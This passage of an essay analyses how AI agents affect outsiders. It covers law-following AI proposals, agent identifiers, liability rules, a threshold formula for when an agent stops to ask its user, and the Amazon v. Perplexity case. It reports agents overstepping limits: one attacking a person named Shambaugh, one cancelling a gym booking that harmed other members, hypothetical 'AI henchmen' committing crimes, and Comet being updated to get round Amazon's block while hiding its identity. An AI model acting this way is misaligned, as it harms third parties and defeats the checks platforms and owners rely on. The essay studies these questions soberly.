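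In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws. They warn of "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for their principals more obediently than any human accomplice. They also argue that the law could place duties on AI systems without giving them rights. Their proposal would rule out Dana's lie about the gearbox, but it is harder to apply to vague or minor laws. An agent often lacks the facts that a judge would have, and requiring it to obey every law would mean obeying bad ones too. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid some of these problems by concentrating on core areas such as criminal and constitutional law, but this leaves out many small harms to strangers.

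Other researchers want to make agents traceable. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that would let the people and services an agent deals with identify the system and get relevant information about it. Their later work includes tying an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Shavit and colleagues recommend something similar in the OpenAI white paper discussed earlier. An identifier linked to an owner would have helped both Shambaugh and the company whose service slowed down under a misconfigured price monitor.

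Traceability can harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a woman whose agent is looking for a refuge from an abusive husband. Identifiers for agents could work like number plates, which anyone can note down but a stranger can't normally use to look up the driver's name without a good reason. The owner of an open-source agent could still remove the identifier, so the system would work only if websites treated unidentified agents with more suspicion.

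In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest holding the people and companies that use AI systems responsible, and judging the systems by objective standards of reasonable behaviour because it makes little sense to ask what a program intended. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, whether or not they bought the product. Those categories do not include a lost place in a gym class. The directive also exempts free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

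### What the two sides still dispute

Supporters of loyal agents and supporters of limits disagree mostly about conduct that is lawful, or whose legality nobody has tested, such as silence about a gearbox. Few on either side want an agent to commit fraud or to bargain badly for its owner.

The decision rule used earlier for car tracking and emergency braking can express the dispute. Suppose an agent is unsure whether its next step will hurt an outsider. Let p be the chance that it will, H the harm, L the cost to the user of stopping to ask, and w the weight the agent gives to the outsider's losses, from 0 to 1. The agent should stop when

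p > L / (L + wH)

If w = 0, the right-hand side is 1 and the agent never stops to ask. If the harm is 50 times the burden of asking, an agent that counts the harm in full (w = 1) stops when p exceeds about 2%, while one that counts it at a tenth (w = 0.1) stops only when p exceeds about 17%. Existing laws effectively require a higher w for certain harms. The two sides disagree about what w should be for other harms and who should choose it.

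Supporters of loyalty can argue that legislators should decide what people owe to strangers. A developer that adds its own moral rules to everyone's errands exercises great power over its users, who did not elect it. Supporters of limits can reply that legislators wrote the law for people, who are slow, get embarrassed and sometimes refuse. One gym member who finds a way to book early is a nuisance, but if a thousand members' agents do it, the booking rules stop working for everybody else. This reply is convincing where small harms multiply or the outsider has no agent, but much less so where the two parties to a bargain can look after themselves or the outsider is a large company.

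### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In the best-known court case about AI agents, the outsider is Amazon, one of the world's largest shops. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Before Comet's release, Amazon said that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), which describes what Amazon told Perplexity. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a *user-agent string*. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

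PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

The central question was whether a user's permission also covers the assistant. Customers have the right to log in to their own accounts, and Perplexity's supporters see the assistant as a way to do that, like any other browser feature. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, supports Perplexity and argues that the company does not enter Amazon's computers, because the users operate the tool.

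Amazon argues that customers can't pass on a permission they don't have. A shop may welcome a customer and still turn away someone the customer sends. Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users willingly gave that company their passwords.

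| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | A district judge bars Comet's assistant from Amazon until the case is decided |
| 17 March | The Ninth Circuit puts that order on hold |
| 4 August | The Ninth Circuit cancels the order |
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit rejects Amazon's latest attempt to bar the assistant |
| 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint in the district court |

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts that the district judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity, whatever its customers had allowed. The appeals court disagreed about who was accessing Amazon's servers. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026) and reasoned that Perplexity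 does not "access" the servers, because users reach Amazon through their own computers with the tool's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people who use agents criminals. An order against Perplexity, they wrote, "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

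The ruling concerns two anti-hacking laws and a temporary order, so it does not establish a general right to send an agent wherever its owner may go. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as for a civil wrong, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, asks how this affects those customers. If the user is the one who acts, a website may also sue the user, perhaps over something the agent did without their knowledge.

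Treating the agent as a tool helps third parties in one way, by making a person responsible for what the agent does. In the gym case, the same reasoning would suggest that Bird, rather than the agent, accessed the booking system. But the court did not consider an agent that does something its user never asked for, and a victim would still have to find the user.

### When the outsider is a platform

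Amazon has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon is developing similar tools, such as "Buy For Me". According to Law360, Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and "bombard" users with advertisements. Losing revenue because customers see fewer advertisements is much like losing sales to a better rival, and is a poor reason to restrict an agent.

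Amazon also has arguments that do not depend on advertising. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that Amazon told the court in August that website owners are best placed to guard the public against "potentially destructive AI agents". The gym case gives this some support, since a system that could recognise and restrict agents might have protected the other members. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software, as he understands it, helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. Ticketmaster's restrictions also protected ordinary fans. An agent that ignored every rule its owner found inconvenient would harm people like them.

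It therefore matters whom a website's refusal protects. A limit of four tickets per customer protects other buyers, while a ban on comparing prices mostly protects the seller. This distinction seems fairer than always giving the user or the platform the final say, though courts would find some cases hard to sort, and website owners can always describe a commercial rule as a safety measure.

Perplexity's refusal to let Amazon identify its assistant is the hardest part of its conduct to defend, because an agent can be loyal to its user and still disclose what it is. However, Amazon wanted to identify the assistant in order to block it, and an honest agent would have been the easiest to block. Proposals for identifying agents therefore also need a rule that limits when a dominant platform may block an agent that has identified itself. The market regulation that Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar recommend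 could serve this purpose. A user-agent string would also do little for somebody like Shambaugh, since it identifies the software and not its owner.

The dispute has since spread to Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon compares such assistants to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says it keeps people's passwords in secure storage and that Muse can't see them.

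In its amended complaint against Perplexity, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses the company of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The servers' role could be important. Ropes & Gray note that the assistant needs instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from the user. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does to help, and suggests that at some point the provider becomes the one who acts. The appeals court did not decide where that point lies, and the case has returned to the district court.

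### Why written rules may not reach the product

Perplexity, not Anthropic or OpenAI, designed Comet and chose what its assistant would do when Amazon refused it. No developer's published principles settled that question. Many other products are built on models whose developers' principles leave similar choices to the people who build the products.

Training is one reason for the gap. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and promises to be open about the differences. If Bird's account is right, the gym cancellation was one of those differences. The constitution is also limited to the company's mainline, general-purpose models, as Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

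Outsiders can't easily enforce such a document either. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for aligning a model, not a binding statement or a source of legal liability. The gym member could point to the passage on third parties, but it gives them no claim against Anthropic. They might also struggle to find the passage, because Anthropic wrote the text mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. Shany argues that Anthropic should also have produced a version for the public.

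Product teams then decide how much the principles matter in practice. A model's developer can tell it to be careful before irreversible actions, but somebody else may choose whether the product pauses before sending an email or how much of the owner's computer the agent can reach. OpenClaw runs commands without asking by default, whichever company's model it uses. Although nothing in the product makes the model stop, it can still stop and ask the owner in the chat, so the default does not excuse everything the model does.

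Open-source tools also upset the division of labour that Anthropic and OpenAI assume, in which a developer or operator sits between the company and the user. Anthropic expects operators to accept its usage policies and to take responsibility for how people use Claude on their platforms. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is both operator and user, so there is no business in between with a reputation to protect or a way to handle complaints. The owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh switched between several companies' models, so no single set of rules covered everything it did. An owner who uses an open-weight model can even retrain it to drop rules they dislike.

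A product's design can sometimes protect outsiders without relying on the model to apply a principle. At the gym, a tool limited to Bird's own bookings would have done this. The airline in the opening example could require the assistant to list every affected traveller before it changes a booking.
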